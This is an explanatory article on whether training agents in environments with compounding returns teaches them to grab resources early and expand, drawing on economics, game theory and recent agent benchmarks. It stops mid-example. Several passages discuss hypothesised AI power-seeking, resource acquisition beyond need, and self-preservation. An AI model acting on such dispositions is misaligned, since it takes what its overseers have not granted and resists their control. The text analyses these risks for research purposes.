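# Do environments with compounding returns train agents to grab resources early and expand?

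## The question and the terms it needs

A compounding return is a gain that itself produces further gains, so holdings grow in proportion to their size rather than by a fixed amount. Money earning compound interest grows this way, and so does a fish stock that nobody overfishes. Many of the environments in which researchers train and test artificial intelligence (AI) systems have compounding returns, including strategy games where cities produce settlers who found more cities, simulated businesses where profit buys more stock, and small artificial worlds where resources regrow. Some AI safety researchers worry that training in such environments will teach systems to take resources early and keep expanding, and that the systems will do the same in settings where people do not want them to.

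### A firm that runs for 100 steps

In a simple example, a computer program manages a simulated firm that starts with 100 coins. At each of 100 steps, the program may spend or invest each coin the firm holds. Spent coins leave the firm and go to the owner, while each invested coin returns at the next step as 1.05 coins.

The program is the agent, and the firm with its market is the environment. One run from step 1 to step 100 is an episode. The reward is the score for each step, here one point per coin spent. A policy is the rule, learned or computed, that the agent uses to pick an action in each situation. The optimal policy is the one that earns the most expected reward in a given environment, whether or not training finds it. Reinforcement learning (RL) is training that makes actions more likely when they have led to more reward.

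An agent that spends all 100 coins at step 1 earns 100 points. If it keeps those coins invested, spends the 5 coins of growth at each step and spends the original 100 at the end, it earns 595. If it reinvests the growth too and spends nothing until step 100, it earns about 12,524. The difference between 595 and 12,524 comes entirely from compounding.

The policy that ends with 12,524 points earns nothing for 99 steps, so it would look like a failure if judged by its reward at step 50. During those steps the firm's value rises, meaning the reward that the agent can expect from its present situation onward. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists mistaking reward for value among the practical pitfalls of the field. The end of the episode also matters. A coin invested at step 100 comes back after the episode has ended, so a policy of always investing scores zero. The survey *Reinforcement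 Learning* notes more generally that an agent with a known lifetime may need to change its policy as the remaining time shrinks.

So far a coin at step 100 has counted as much as a coin at step 1. RL often weights them differently, through a discount factor: a number between 0 and 1, written γ, that multiplies a reward once for each step of delay. The agent then maximises

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

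where r₀ is the reward now and r₁ the reward one step later. With γ = 0.99, the 12,524 coins at step 100 count from the standpoint of step 1 as about 4,630, still far more than the 100 available at once. With γ = 0.9 they count as less than half a coin, and the agent does better to spend everything immediately. The firm and its growth rate are the same in both cases; investing pays only where growth outruns the discount.

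A convenient summary of γ is the effective horizon, roughly how many steps ahead rewards still count:

effective horizon ≈ 1 / (1 − γ)

The formula comes from adding up the weights. Receiving one coin per step forever is worth 1 + γ + γ² + …, which sums to 1/(1 − γ). At γ = 0.9 the total is 10, the same as if the first ten steps counted in full and later steps counted for nothing. At γ = 0.99 the total is 100. The weights actually shrink gradually, so about 65% of the total at γ = 0.9 comes from the first ten steps.

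Designers choose this number, and they do not always match it to the length of the task. *Simple Agent, Complex Environment* (2021) fixes a horizon of τ steps, sets γ = 1 − 1/τ, and lengthens the horizon as the agent gathers data. *POMRL* (2022) gives a reason to start with a short horizon. It studies agents that plan with an estimated model of their environment, and finds that the best planning horizon is shorter when the estimate rests on little data. An agent may therefore train with a much shorter horizon than its environment would reward. An episode with a fixed end needs no discount, because the sum of rewards is finite anyway, and the only horizon is then the time left in the episode. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) notes that leaving γ out also avoids a systematic bias towards short-term reward.

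A longer horizon is different from a preference for larger holdings. *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a fork where one branch gives rewards of 0, then 50, then −50, like a loan that must be repaid. With discount factor γ, that branch is worth 50γ − 50γ², and the best policy takes it only at intermediate values of γ. When γ is very small, the 50 adds little, and when γ is close to 1, the −50 offsets almost all of it.

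### Four behaviours under one name

"Resource grabbing" is a loose phrase, and it covers at least four things that a firm might do.

- Reinvestment puts gains back into growth instead of spending them on what earns reward now. The firm above does this whenever it invests a coin.
- Early acquisition takes resources sooner, or in larger amounts, than present needs require. A builder who buys a year's timber in the first week does this, even if the timber only lies in the yard and nothing grows from it.
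- Expansion continues to enlarge holdings or territory as the episode goes on, as when a shop with nine branches opens a tenth.
- Exclusion keeps other agents from resources, by occupying, blocking or attacking. A shipping company that rents the only free berth in a harbour and leaves it empty, so that a competitor cannot land, practises exclusion without growing at all.

The firm with 100 coins can reinvest for 99 steps without excluding anyone, because no one else is there. Bansal, Schilbe and Barnes (2026) give a fuller example in *Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences*, where a language model runs a simulated produce wholesaler for 90 days. The model buys fruit and vegetables, sells them to shoppers and restaurants, and uses the takings for the next orders. No rival buyer competes for the supply, and growth is capped because demand is limited and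 the stock rots. The models' main failure was buying too little, the opposite of grabbing. Each of the nine models examined closely bought between 5% and 42% less produce by weight than a simple fixed rule, and the runs that bought less earned less, so buying more and sooner would have been ordinary good management.

Expansion and exclusion are harder to distinguish once others share the map. In *Rome Wasn't Built in One Turn*, Liu, Che and colleagues (2026) trained a language-model agent in Freeciv, an open-source strategy game in which a player leads a civilisation from its first settlers. The player can enlarge a city and research technologies without taking anything from others, or can fight the neighbours for what they hold. But a new city on a finite map also occupies land that a rival might have used. Expansion can therefore exclude others without any hostile move, and an observer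 who counts only attacks will miss it.

Much of the safety literature uses the term "power-seeking", which means choosing actions that increase the ability to achieve many different goals. Any of the four behaviours can increase that ability. But a large stock of something is weak evidence of power-seeking until one knows what its holder could do with it. A warehouse full of ageing lettuce, for example, has very few uses, whereas money is useful for most purposes.

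### Three claims that need different evidence

The worry about environments with compounding returns combines claims about what is optimal, what training produces, and what happens after training. Each could be true while the others are false.

The optimality claim is that when returns compound, the best policy includes acquiring resources early. One can calculate the best plan for the 100-coin firm on paper, and growth theory and the theorems on power-seeking extend this analysis to wider classes of environment. Watching trained agents is a poor substitute for these calculations, because an agent may have settled on a policy well short of the best. The answer can also differ between behaviours. For example, a calculation that favours reinvestment for a lone firm doesn't show whether attacking a neighbour is optimal.

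The learning claim is that training finds such a policy. Testing it requires comparing trained agents with the same agents before training and, where it can be computed, with the optimal policy. A rising score is not enough to establish the claim. In *StoreBench*, Raghuvanshi, Vedere and Wang (2026) used RL to train an open language model, Qwen3.5-27B, to run a simulated online clothes shop. Growth in net assets made up 70% of the score. On tasks outside the training set, the share of episodes that ended in profit rose from 3% to 72%. Yet the trained agent placed fewer purchase orders than the untrained one, and Raghuvanshi and colleagues attribute most of the gain to shipping orders on time and dealing with returned goods. This shows that an agent can learn to make money without learning to accumulate, but the result comes from a single training run whose tasks lasted only 7 to 15 simulated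 days, which gives returns little time to compound.

Carry-over means that behaviour learned in training appears in new situations. The carry-over claim here is that the habit persists where returns do not compound, or where people do not want the agent to take anything. To test this, an experimenter has to move the trained agent into a different environment, and ideally compare it with a second agent trained without compounding returns. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022) present the usual version of the claim in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*. They argue that many real tasks require resources, so training on many tasks could consistently reinforce a goal of acquiring them, much as evolution left humans with goals that once correlated with reproductive success.

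That is a conjecture, and the closest experiment that Ngo and colleagues cite is small. Langosco and co-workers rewarded an agent for opening boxes, each of which required a key. During training there were more boxes than keys, so every key was useful. At test time there were more keys than boxes, and the agent kept competently collecting keys even though most of them no longer opened anything. Having keys did not produce more keys, though, so the experiment leaves open whether compounding makes a habit of collecting things past their usefulness stronger or more likely.

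The reward an agent earns in training doesn't show why it invests, either. Two agents could both invest every coin until step 100 of the simulated firm, one because it calculates at each step whether investing is still profitable, and the other because it has learned the rule "gather until the last step". Their training scores would be identical, so RL would not favor either one. If both were moved to a firm where each invested coin returns only 0.9 coins, only the agent that does the calculation would stop investing. Even that agent might take things that people would rather it left alone, if taking them is profitable and the reward doesn't penalize it.

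### Why the question arises now

For a long time, the agents that faced compounding returns were specialised game players. Developers now also test language models on long simulated jobs with a financial score. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation that republishes the results, Vending-Bench 2, made by the company Andon Labs, scores a model by its money balance after a simulated year of running a vending machine. *CEO-Bench* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026) tracks a 500-day startup by its cash on hand. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, published in late 2025, Evan Hubinger, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, argued that the main concern is the step from testing models on such tasks to training them, because training a model to run a business well over a long period explicitly selects for resource acquisition, self-preservation and the pursuit of power. He added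 that developers had not yet done much training of this kind. The argument moves quickly from the claim that acquisition earns reward to the claim that a trained model will have a general disposition towards it, and the evidence for those two claims is of quite different quality.

By the autumn of 2026, such training was appearing in published research, at least with small open models. Examples include the shop, the wholesaler and Liu and colleagues' Freeciv agent. The Freeciv agent is the clearest current example because the game has growth, rivals and a long delay before the payoff. The agent, built on the language model Qwen3-8B, plays one of four civilisations on a map of 1,000 tiles against three built-in computer players. It is trained to maximise its final score after up to 120 turns, with γ = 1, so points gained late are not discounted. The score counts citizens, technologies, wonders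 and culture, among other things.

The game reproduces the firm's choice between spending and investing. Liu and colleagues call a pair of positions a scoreboard trap when the position with the higher score now leads to the lower score later. Under the main set of rules, 26% of the pairs they could rank were traps, and the rate fell from 55% in the first tenth of the game to 8% in the last. Delayed returns on investment explain part of this, but a rival's attack can also undo an early lead, so not every trap is a case of patience being rewarded. When five frontier language models were asked which position in a trap would turn out better, they were right only 26% to 34% of the time, below the 50% expected from guessing.

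Liu and colleagues therefore trained a separate model to estimate the value of positions from how replayed games turned out, and used its estimates as an extra reward during play. When training games began with 80 turns left, this raised the agent's average final score by 8.9 points, compared with 5.0 for a reward based on the final score alone and 0.8 for one based on the current scoreboard. Over the full 120 turns, the advantage nearly disappeared. Agents trained on the final score, on the scoreboard, and on the best mixture that included the estimates finished with between 23.2 and 23.4 points, up from 7.4 for the untrained agent.

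Training of this sort clearly makes an agent better at a game that rewards growth, but it is less clear how the agent improves. A player can raise a Freeciv score by founding cities, developing the ones it has or conquering rivals. Survival probably accounts for part of the gain, since the untrained model lost its whole civilisation in 30% of games and the best trained agents did so in about 4%. Finding out whether the agent learned early acquisition, expansion or exclusion would require counting settlers, cities and wars turn by turn, before and after training.

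## When a single agent should invest before it spends

The optimality claim is easiest to check for an agent that has no rivals and cannot lose its holdings, because a short calculation gives the exact best policy. Suppose the 100-coin firm's invested coins grow by any proportion g at each step, instead of 5%. The reward is still one point per coin spent, so it is linear, meaning that the thousandth coin spent earns as much as the first.

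### Growth against discount

A coin spent now earns 1 point. If the agent invests the coin for one step and then spends it, the coin earns 1 + g points one step later, which are worth γ(1 + g) points now. After n steps of investment it is worth

[γ(1 + g)]ⁿ

points from today's standpoint. If γ(1 + g) is above 1, this value rises with every step of waiting, so the agent should invest everything until the last step and then spend it all. If γ(1 + g) is below 1, the value falls from the start and the agent should spend everything at once. Every coin faces the same comparison, so splitting the coins between the two uses is never better than the better extreme. The timing is irrelevant only when γ(1 + g) equals exactly 1.

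Suppose γ = 0.99 and g = 2%. Then γ(1 + g) is 1.0098, only just above 1, yet the best policy invests every coin for 99 steps. By step 100 the firm holds about 710 coins, 7.1 times its starting stock. Discounted to step 1, those coins are worth about 263 points, compared with 100 for spending the starting stock immediately.

If g is 0.5% instead, returns still compound, and a firm that invested throughout would end with 164 coins. But γ(1 + g) is now 0.99495, so those 164 coins are worth only about 61 points at step 1, and the agent does best to spend its 100 coins immediately. With γ = 0.99, the best policy switches from spending to saving when g rises above about 1.01% per step. A small change in either γ or g can therefore determine whether the agent should save everything or spend everything.

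When investing first is the better choice, delay shrinks the final stock. If the firm leaves its coins idle for the first ten steps at g = 2%, it ends with 5.8 times its starting stock instead of 7.1, a loss of about 18%. Ten idle steps in the middle of the episode would lose the same 18%, since each step of growth multiplies the stock by 1.02. The timing of an extra coin does matter, because an earlier coin has more steps to grow. A coin gained at step 1 becomes 7.1 coins by step 100, while one gained at step 90 becomes only 1.2.

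A lone agent therefore has a reason to acquire coins early as well as to reinvest them. At step 1, it should be willing to give up as much as 2.63 points of reward for one more coin, even though it has no immediate use for the coin. At step 90, it should give up no more than 1.10 points. With g = 0.5%, a coin is never worth more than the 1 point it earns when spent, so the agent has no reason to give up more than that for a coin at any step.

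The rule also depends on the episode ending. If the firm ran forever and γ(1 + g) were above 1, waiting one more step would always increase the discounted return, but an agent that always waited would earn nothing, so no best policy would exist.

### Investments that need time to pay back

The firm can spend the coins it has invested, whereas a factory owner can consume the factory's output but not the building. *Solution to an Open Question about Optimal Economic Growth Models* (Huong, Kaya and Yen, 2023) completes the exact solution for an economy of the second kind, in which output is proportional to capital, reward is linear in consumption and the final date is fixed.

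Write A for the output that a unit of capital yields each year. Write b for the sum of two drains: the growth of the workforce, which spreads the capital over more people, and the rate at which later consumption loses weight. If A is no greater than b, the economy should save nothing. If A is greater than b, it should save its whole income until

(1/b) × ln(A / (A − b))

years before the end, and save nothing after that. With A = 5% and b = 2%, the switch comes about 25.5 years before the end. A planner with 100 years should therefore save everything for the first 74.5 years. A planner with 25 years should never invest at all, although growth outruns the drains by just as much.

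The formula gives a payback time. A unit of capital that yields 0.05 units a year takes 20 years to yield one full unit, and the drains lengthen that to 25.5 years. If an agent cannot turn its investments back into reward, investing is worthwhile only if growth exceeds the discount and the episode is long enough for the investment to return what the agent put in.

### Cookie Clicker

The online game Cookie Clicker has the same structure, with purchases in whole units. Players spend cookies on items that bake more cookies. Demaine, Ito and colleagues (2018), in *Cookie Clicker*, work out the fastest way to play. In their basic version, the player starts with no cookies and an income of 1 cookie per second, and wants to collect M cookies in the shortest time. An item costs y cookies and raises the income by x cookies per second.

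The first result is a proof that a player who intends to buy an item next should buy it as soon as it is affordable. Suppose the player earns G cookies per second and the item adds x to that rate. A player who waits t seconds before buying collects Gt cookies during the wait, while a player who buys immediately collects (G + x)t in the same time. Both end up with the same item at the same price, but the prompt buyer has xt more cookies. The argument assumes that the purchase is already part of the best plan, so it doesn't establish that buying is a good idea.

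The best play therefore has two phases. In the buying phase, the player buys the next item as soon as they have enough cookies. In the waiting phase, the player buys nothing and lets the cookies pile up to M.

To find where the buying phase should end, compare two options for a player with income G and no cookies. Waiting for the goal takes M/G seconds. Buying one more item and then waiting takes

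y/G + M/(G + x)

seconds. Buying is slower than waiting once

G > Mx/y − x.

Demaine and colleagues also show that if one more purchase would not be worthwhile, any longer series of purchases would not be either. The player should therefore stop buying permanently once G passes this limit.

With x = 1, y = 10 and M = 200, the limit is 200/10 − 1 = 19. The player takes 10 seconds to earn enough for the first item, 5 for the second, 3.3 for the third, and about half a second for the eighteenth. Those 18 purchases take 35 seconds and bring the income to 19, at which point a nineteenth item would not change the total time. Waiting for 200 cookies takes another 10.5 seconds, for a total of about 45 seconds, compared with 200 for a player who buys nothing. But when the buying ends after 35 seconds, the buyer has no cookies, while the player who never bought has 35.

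With M = 20 the limit falls to 1, the player's starting income. Buying one item takes 10 seconds, and collecting 20 cookies at an income of 2 takes another 10. The total is 20 seconds, the same as when buying nothing, and a second item would make the player slower. The items and their growth are the same as before, but a player who needs only 20 cookies gains nothing from expanding.

In the real game, each purchase raises an item's price by 15%, so expansion ends sooner. With M = 200 and a first item at 10 cookies, the seventh item costs 23 cookies and is the last one worth buying. The player reaches the goal in about 59 seconds. The difference grows with the size of the goal. If M rises to 2,000, a player should buy 198 items at fixed prices but only 17 at rising prices. Rising prices reduce the number of worthwhile purchases, but the player should still make those purchases promptly.

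The best plan also tends to begin with small purchases. Demaine and colleagues give an example with a goal of M = 10,000 cookies and two items, each of which doubles in price every time it is bought. One starts at 10 cookies and adds 1 to the income, and the other starts at 9,999 and adds 10,000. The expensive item adds far more income per cookie spent, but saving for it from an income of 1 takes nearly 10,000 seconds. A player who buys seven of the cheap items and then waits reaches the goal in about 1,480 seconds.

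The sum y/x + y/G is a better guide to what to buy than income per cookie. It adds the time an item takes to pay for itself to the time the player takes to afford it. Finding the best order of purchases is computationally hard in several versions of the game. But when prices rise and the goal is large, always buying the item with the lowest sum reaches the goal in close to the shortest possible time. An agent could therefore get most of the benefit of expansion from a simple rule, without planning the whole game.

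The waiting phase disappears if the goal is a certain income instead of a certain number of cookies. With one item on sale, the player should then buy it at every opportunity until income reaches the target. Scoring productive capacity removes the reason to stop investing, because the player never has to convert it into anything else.

### Rewards that flatten out

All the policies so far are extreme because the reward is linear. Many rewards are concave, so each further unit adds less than the one before. Suppose the firm's reward at each step is the logarithm of the number of coins it spends, so that going from 1 coin to 2 adds as much as going from 100 to 200. With γ = 0.99, g = 2% and 100 steps as before, the best policy spends about 1.6 coins at step 1 and raises its spending by 0.98% at each step, to about 4.1 coins at step 100. Holdings peak at around 107 coins near step 30, compared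 with 710 under the linear reward, and then decline to nothing.

The mathematician and philosopher Frank Ramsey (1928), in *A Mathematical Theory of Saving*, analysed this trade-off for a whole nation. He assumed a community that lives forever and gives later enjoyment the same weight as present enjoyment. He also assumed that there is a highest obtainable rate of enjoyment, which he called Bliss. The community should save enough to reach Bliss or approach it, but it should not save its whole income, because faster saving leaves less to enjoy on the way. Ramsey's rule for the right amount is

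rate of saving × marginal utility of spending = Bliss − present rate of enjoyment

where the marginal utility of spending is the enjoyment that one more pound would add.

Ramsey credits the economist John Maynard Keynes with a simple argument for the rule, shown here with numbers from Ramsey's own illustration. Suppose a family has an income of £500 a year, spends £200 and saves £300. Spending £200 a year gives it 3 units of enjoyment a year, and bliss is 8 units a year. If the family spends one pound more this year, it reaches each later stage of its plan 1/300 of a year late. It therefore has 1/300 of a year less at 8 units and 1/300 of a year more at 3, a loss of 5/300, or 1/60 of a unit. The extra pound also adds about 1/60 of a unit of enjoyment this year. The gain and loss balance, so £300 is the right amount to save. Ramsey remarked that this was much more than anyone would normally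 suggest.

Economists now usually write the Keynes–Ramsey rule in a form that includes discounting. Let r be the return on investment and δ the discount rate, which for small values is about 1 − γ. Let σ measure how sharply the reward flattens: when spending rises by 1%, the value of a further unit falls by σ%. The derivation in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ramsey and Intergenerational Welfare Economics* (2019) compares spending a unit now with spending it slightly later. Postponing the unit earns the return r. It costs δ because the reward comes later, and if spending is growing it also costs σ times that growth, because the unit arrives when the agent already spends more. On the best path these cancel out, which gives

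growth rate of spending = (r − δ) / σ.

For the firm with the logarithmic reward, r is 2%, δ is about 1% and σ is 1, so spending should grow by about 1% per step, and it does.

The condition γ(1 + g) > 1 becomes r > δ in this formula. With a linear reward, it determines whether the agent invests everything or nothing, whereas with a concave reward it determines whether spending rises or falls over time. An agent with a concave reward may keep most of its coins invested in either case. If g were 0.5%, the firm above would still spend 1.6 coins at step 1, but its spending would then shrink by about half a percent per step. Ramsey wrote that if such a decline continued forever, the community would use up its capital, borrow what it could and sink towards bare subsistence.

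If the return r is constant and the economy never ends, the rule also sets the share of income to save at (r − δ)/(σr). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calculates this share for a return of 5% a year, using values of σ and δ that the economists William Cline, William Nordhaus and Nicholas Stern chose in their studies of climate change.

| Values from | σ | δ per year | Share of income to save | Growth of consumption per year |
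|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cline | 1.5 | 0 | 67% | 3.3% |
| Nordhaus | 1 | 3% | 40% | 2.0% |
| Stern | 1 | 0.1% | 98% | 4.9% |

With Stern's values the reward is logarithmic, and the best policy still invests nearly everything. A concave reward therefore does little to limit investment when the agent is very patient and returns don't diminish. It doesn't necessarily stop expansion either. If the 100-step firm with the logarithmic reward ran forever, the agent would spend 1% of its holdings at each step, and its holdings would still grow by almost 1% per step without limit. The firm stayed small because the episode was so short that the agent had to start spending its capital early.

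Expansion stops when returns diminish. QuantEcon's *Optimal Growth I*, an online lecture in computational economics, models an agent whose capital k produces k^α units of output, multiplied by a random shock. With α = 0.4, doubling the capital raises output by only about 32%. The reward is the logarithm of consumption, and the discount factor is 0.96. Under the best policy, the agent always saves 38.4% of its output, which is exactly α times the discount factor.

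The fraction is the same for a poor agent and a rich one, and in good years and bad, so the best policy has no special period of early sacrifice. But capital grows fastest at the beginning, because it is most productive when there is little of it. Without shocks, an agent that starts with 0.01 units of capital has 0.061 after one step, 0.125 after two and 0.167 after three, and its stock then levels off near 0.203. An observer who saw only the first three steps might conclude that the agent was determined to expand. Researchers can also use the exact formula to check how close a trained agent comes to the best policy.

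### Grow, stay, run down

Ramsey also considered a person who lives for a fixed number of years and wants to leave heirs more than the starting capital. If the life is short, the person should save throughout. If it is long, the person should first build up more capital than the heirs will receive and later spend the excess, which Ramsey called "splashing".

Many long planning problems have solutions of this shape. According to *Turnpike in optimal control and beyond* (Trélat and Zuazua, 2025), the economist Paul Samuelson and his co-authors named the pattern by comparing it to a trip on a turnpike, an American toll highway. The best route for a long journey joins the highway, stays on it for most of the distance and leaves it near the destination, even if this adds a few miles at both ends, while a short journey may be better without the highway.

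*Dissipativity and optimal control* (Grüne, 2021) gives an example in which an owner puts x units into a company and gets back 5x^0.34 after one period, including the original investment. The owner divides this between consumption and the next investment, and the reward is the logarithm of consumption, without discounting. The best level to maintain is about 2.23 units, which returns 6.57 and leaves 4.34 to consume. Maintaining a larger company would leave less to consume. At 4 units, for example, the company would return 8.01, but the owner would have to reinvest 4 and could consume only 4.01.

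Grüne computed the best plans for horizons of 5 to 19 periods. In each plan, investment moves close to 2.23, stays there and drops to zero at the end. The longer plans spend their extra periods near 2.23. Formally, the turnpike property means that for any distance from the steady level, however small, there is a limit to how long the best plan stays further away than that, and the limit doesn't depend on the length of the horizon. If the episode in such a problem is made ten times longer, the agent builds up to the same level in about the same time and then stays there longer, so it doesn't grow ten times as much.

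Trélat and Zuazua prove a stronger version for systems with linear dynamics and quadratic costs. At time t of a plan that lasts until T, the distance from the steady level is at most a constant times

e^(−νt) + e^(−ν(T−t))

where ν is a positive number that depends on the system. The first term shrinks as the plan gets under way and the second grows as the end approaches, so in the middle of a long plan both are tiny. A nearly optimal strategy is to move quickly to the steady level, hold it, and move to the required final state just before the end.

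An agent's starting point and final goal affect the beginning and end of such a plan but have almost no effect on the middle. Two agents with quite different final goals may therefore behave almost identically for most of a long episode. If the steady level is high, both will accumulate resources first, whatever they want them for.

The steady level may also be low. In Grüne's company example, an owner who begins with 8 units should cut the investment back towards 2.23. In another of his examples, which rewards keeping a system within bounds with as little effort as possible, the best level is zero. But in the growth model that Samuelson and his co-authors studied, the turnpike is a path of steady growth at the fastest possible rate, so staying on it means continuing to expand. The theorem gives the shape of a long plan, while the amount the agent should accumulate depends on the returns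 and the reward.

### What compounding needs to be joined with

For a single agent, compounding makes early acquisition optimal only when other features of the environment and the training set-up also favour it. Growth must more than offset discounting. With a linear reward and γ = 0.9, investing is worthwhile only if holdings grow by more than 11.1% per step, while with γ = 0.999, growth of just over 0.1% is enough.

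An investment also has to earn back its cost before the episode ends. In the simulated clothes shop, episodes lasted at most 15 days, so an agent should avoid any investment that takes 20 days to earn back its cost, however good the later returns would be.

Investing first also makes sense only if further gains remain valuable. A player who needs only 20 cookies has no reason to buy a bakery. By contrast, Vending-Bench 2 is close to the extreme linear case because it scores only the final money balance. The agent gives up no reward by waiting, and the last dollar counts as much as the first. The best policy is then to reinvest as long as the investment can still earn back its cost before the end. Unsold stock doesn't count toward the score, so a good agent should also stop buying in time to sell what it has.

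The simulated produce wholesaler faces limited demand, so it has a finite best level of stock, as Grüne's company does. An agent running it should build up to that level promptly and then stop expanding. If a resource does not feed growth, like the builder's timber lying in the yard, these calculations give no reason to take it before it is needed.

These analyses also give no reason for exclusion, and they assume that investments never suddenly vanish. Ramsey considered that assumption the most serious gap in his analysis, because wars and earthquakes destroy the principal as well as the interest.

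## How rivals and the risk of ruin change the answer

An agent with no rivals and no risk of losing its holdings can put off spending for as long as the growth is worth the wait. Rivals give it a reason to invest sooner, because they may take the remaining room to expand before it does. If a disaster can wipe out what the agent has built, it has a reason to invest less.

### Investing to keep a rival out

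Suppose two firms each grow by 5% per step, and one starts 15 steps before the other. The first firm is always about 2.1 times as large as the second. If nothing limits their growth, this head start does not make the second firm any smaller. If they share a market of fixed size, the first firm will hold about two thirds of the market by the time it is full.

In *Investment Strategy and Growth in a New Market*, Spence (1979) studied contests of this kind, in which physical and financial limits restrict how fast firms can grow. Because rivals can't catch up immediately, a firm that enters early or grows quickly can invest pre-emptively, building more than it would otherwise want in order to change what its rivals do.

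For example, suppose the price of a product is 20 minus the number of units on the market. Each unit of capacity costs 8 and makes one unit of the product at no further cost. A firm with no rivals maximizes its profit by building 6 units of capacity. It sells the 6 units at 14 each, for a profit of 36. Now suppose a second firm can see how much capacity the first has built and can then enter the market for a fee of 4.

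If the first firm has built 6 units, the second does best to add 3. It earns 9, pays the entry fee of 4 and keeps 5, so it enters. The price falls to 11 and the first firm's profit falls to 18. If the first firm has built 8 units, the second would earn at most 4, by adding 2. The fee would take all of that, so it has no reason to enter. The first firm then sells 8 units at 12 each and makes a profit of 32.

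The two extra units would be a waste for a lone firm, because they lower its profit from 36 to 32. But when a rival is waiting to enter, the best policy includes adding them to keep the rival out, since the first firm would otherwise end up with 18.

This only works if the capital stays in place. Suppose the first firm could resell capacity at full price, and the second entered anyway with 4 units. The first firm would then earn nothing by keeping all 8 of its units, but would make a profit of 16 by selling 4 of them. The second firm would foresee this sale and enter. The economists Maskin and Tirole argue more generally that a rival has reason to react to a move only if the firm is committed to it for a time, and they give installed capital with little scrap value as an example. *Capital as a Commitment* (Fudenberg and Tirole, 1983) applies the idea to deterring "mobility", which includes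 expansion by established rivals as well as entry by new ones.

The owner must also want to use the capacity once a rival has entered. In a 1977 paper, Spence argued that firms hold idle capacity to deter entry. The economist Avinash Dixit showed that this result rested on a threat the firm would not carry out, according to AUEB's lecture notes *Entry Deterrence and Predation*. The firm in the example would use all its capacity, because against a rival with 2 units it takes in 80 by selling all 8 of its own and 77 by selling 7.

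The rival must see the investment before choosing its own capacity. If both firms chose at the same time, each would build 4 units, and any extra unit would lower the price without influencing the other firm's choice.

The market must also be small enough for keeping the second firm out to be worthwhile. If the price were 40 minus the number of units, the first firm would need 28 units to keep the second out, and would earn at most 112. It could earn 128 by building 16 and letting the second firm in. Lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare call this outcome accommodated entry, and the outcome in the smaller market deterred entry. They also describe blockaded entry, where a firm keeps rivals out without trying. That would happen in the smaller market if the entry fee were above 9, because the 6 units the first firm wanted anyway would be enough to keep the second out.

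Pre-emption doesn't always require a rush. Ruble (2019), in *Preemption with an endogenously sunk cost*, analyses a firm that can buy its capital in small pieces. The firm invests just enough at each point to keep its rival from entering, and it starts selling at the same time a short-sighted firm would.

### When growing fast loses money

These models assume that firms can build whatever they want immediately, or at least foresee what they will need. In *Getting Big Too Fast*, Sterman, Henderson and colleagues (2007) simulated firms that can do neither. Two firms sell a new durable product, modelled on camcorders. Each time a firm's total output doubles, its unit costs fall by 30%, so early sales lead to lower prices and then to more sales. Demand spreads by word of mouth, peaks when most interested households own the product, and then drops to replacement purchases.

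Capacity takes an average of one year to reach its target, so the firms have to forecast demand a year ahead, which they do by assuming that recent growth will continue. An aggressive firm cuts its price and seeks at least 80% of the market. A conservative firm accepts half, and less if it fears that the industry is building too much capacity.

The table shows the present value of each firm's profit over 40 simulated years, in billions of dollars. Sales peak after about 20 years in the slow market and after about 6 in the fast market.

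| Capacity | Market | Both aggressive | Aggressive, against a conservative rival | Conservative, against an aggressive rival | Both conservative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adjusts instantly | Slow | 3.2 | 5.1 | 2.1 | 3.8 |
| Adjusts instantly | Fast | 6.5 | 9.4 | 4.8 | 7.6 |
| One-year lag | Slow | −7.0 | 4.8 | 0.9 | 3.5 |
| One-year lag | Fast | −19.7 | −1.7 | 0.2 | 1.9 |

When capacity adjusts instantly, the firms face a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by being aggressive whatever the other does, but both would earn more if both held back. Sterman and colleagues also call the slow market with a lag a prisoner's dilemma, but their figures fit a game of chicken. In that market, aggression is worthwhile only if the rival gives way, and if both firms are aggressive, each loses 7 billion dollars.

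In the fast market with a lag, aggression loses money even against a rival that gives way. The aggressive firm gets the cost advantage it sought, with unit costs 57% below its rival's, but it is still building for growth when sales peak and soon has more than twice the capacity it can use. Sterman and colleagues compare this with JDS Uniphase, a maker of fibre-optic equipment that expanded rapidly in the late 1990s. When demand collapsed, the firm lost roughly 60 billion dollars in three years and its share price fell 99%.

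Halving the capacity lag makes aggression worthwhile in almost all markets except the fastest. The effect of stronger compounding is less clear. Sterman and colleagues write that a steeper fall in costs makes aggression riskier because falling prices speed up the boom, but their sensitivity figures suggest the opposite.

Several assumptions favour the aggressive firm, since it can't go bankrupt and it knows its rival's building plans almost at once. Others hurt it, such as the assumptions that it can't use spare capacity for a new product and that the pool of customers never grows. More importantly, both firms follow fixed rules, so the simulation doesn't show that rapid expansion is a bad policy for a firm that forecasts well. An agent that trained in the same market thousands of times might learn when sales peak and stop building in time. Sterman and colleagues report that human players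 of a similar game failed to do this even after long practice.

### Losses that end the run

*Ergodicity in reinforcement learning* (Baumann, Noorani and colleagues, 2026) describes a delivery robot choosing between two routes. The direct route earns 90 points, but on each trip there is a 1% chance that someone in the crowd destroys the robot. The safe route is slower and earns 80. The direct route has the higher average per trip, about 89 points, but a robot that always takes it will almost certainly be destroyed eventually.

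An agent that maximises expected total reward can take this into account. The direct route gains 9.1 points per trip on average but carries a 1% chance of losing everything the robot would earn later. The expected loss exceeds the gain whenever those later earnings are worth more than 910 points. If the robot has 100 trips to make, its best plan is to take the safe route for the first 89 and the direct route for the last 11, when it has less future reward to lose.

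Heavy discounting has a similar effect to a short horizon. With a discount factor of 0.9 per trip, the robot should always take the direct route, and with 0.95 it should always take the safe one. A long horizon therefore gives an agent reason to protect its holdings as well as build them up.

### A gamble that grows on average and shrinks for almost everyone

When losses are proportional to holdings, an agent can be ruined without any single fatal event. *Reinforcement learning with non-ergodic reward increments* (Baumann, Noorani and colleagues, 2023) uses a gamble in which an agent starts with 100 coins and a fair coin toss decides each round. Heads adds 50% to the agent's stake, and tails removes 40%. If the agent stakes everything, its expected wealth grows by 5% per round, because the average of 1.5 and 0.6 is 1.05.

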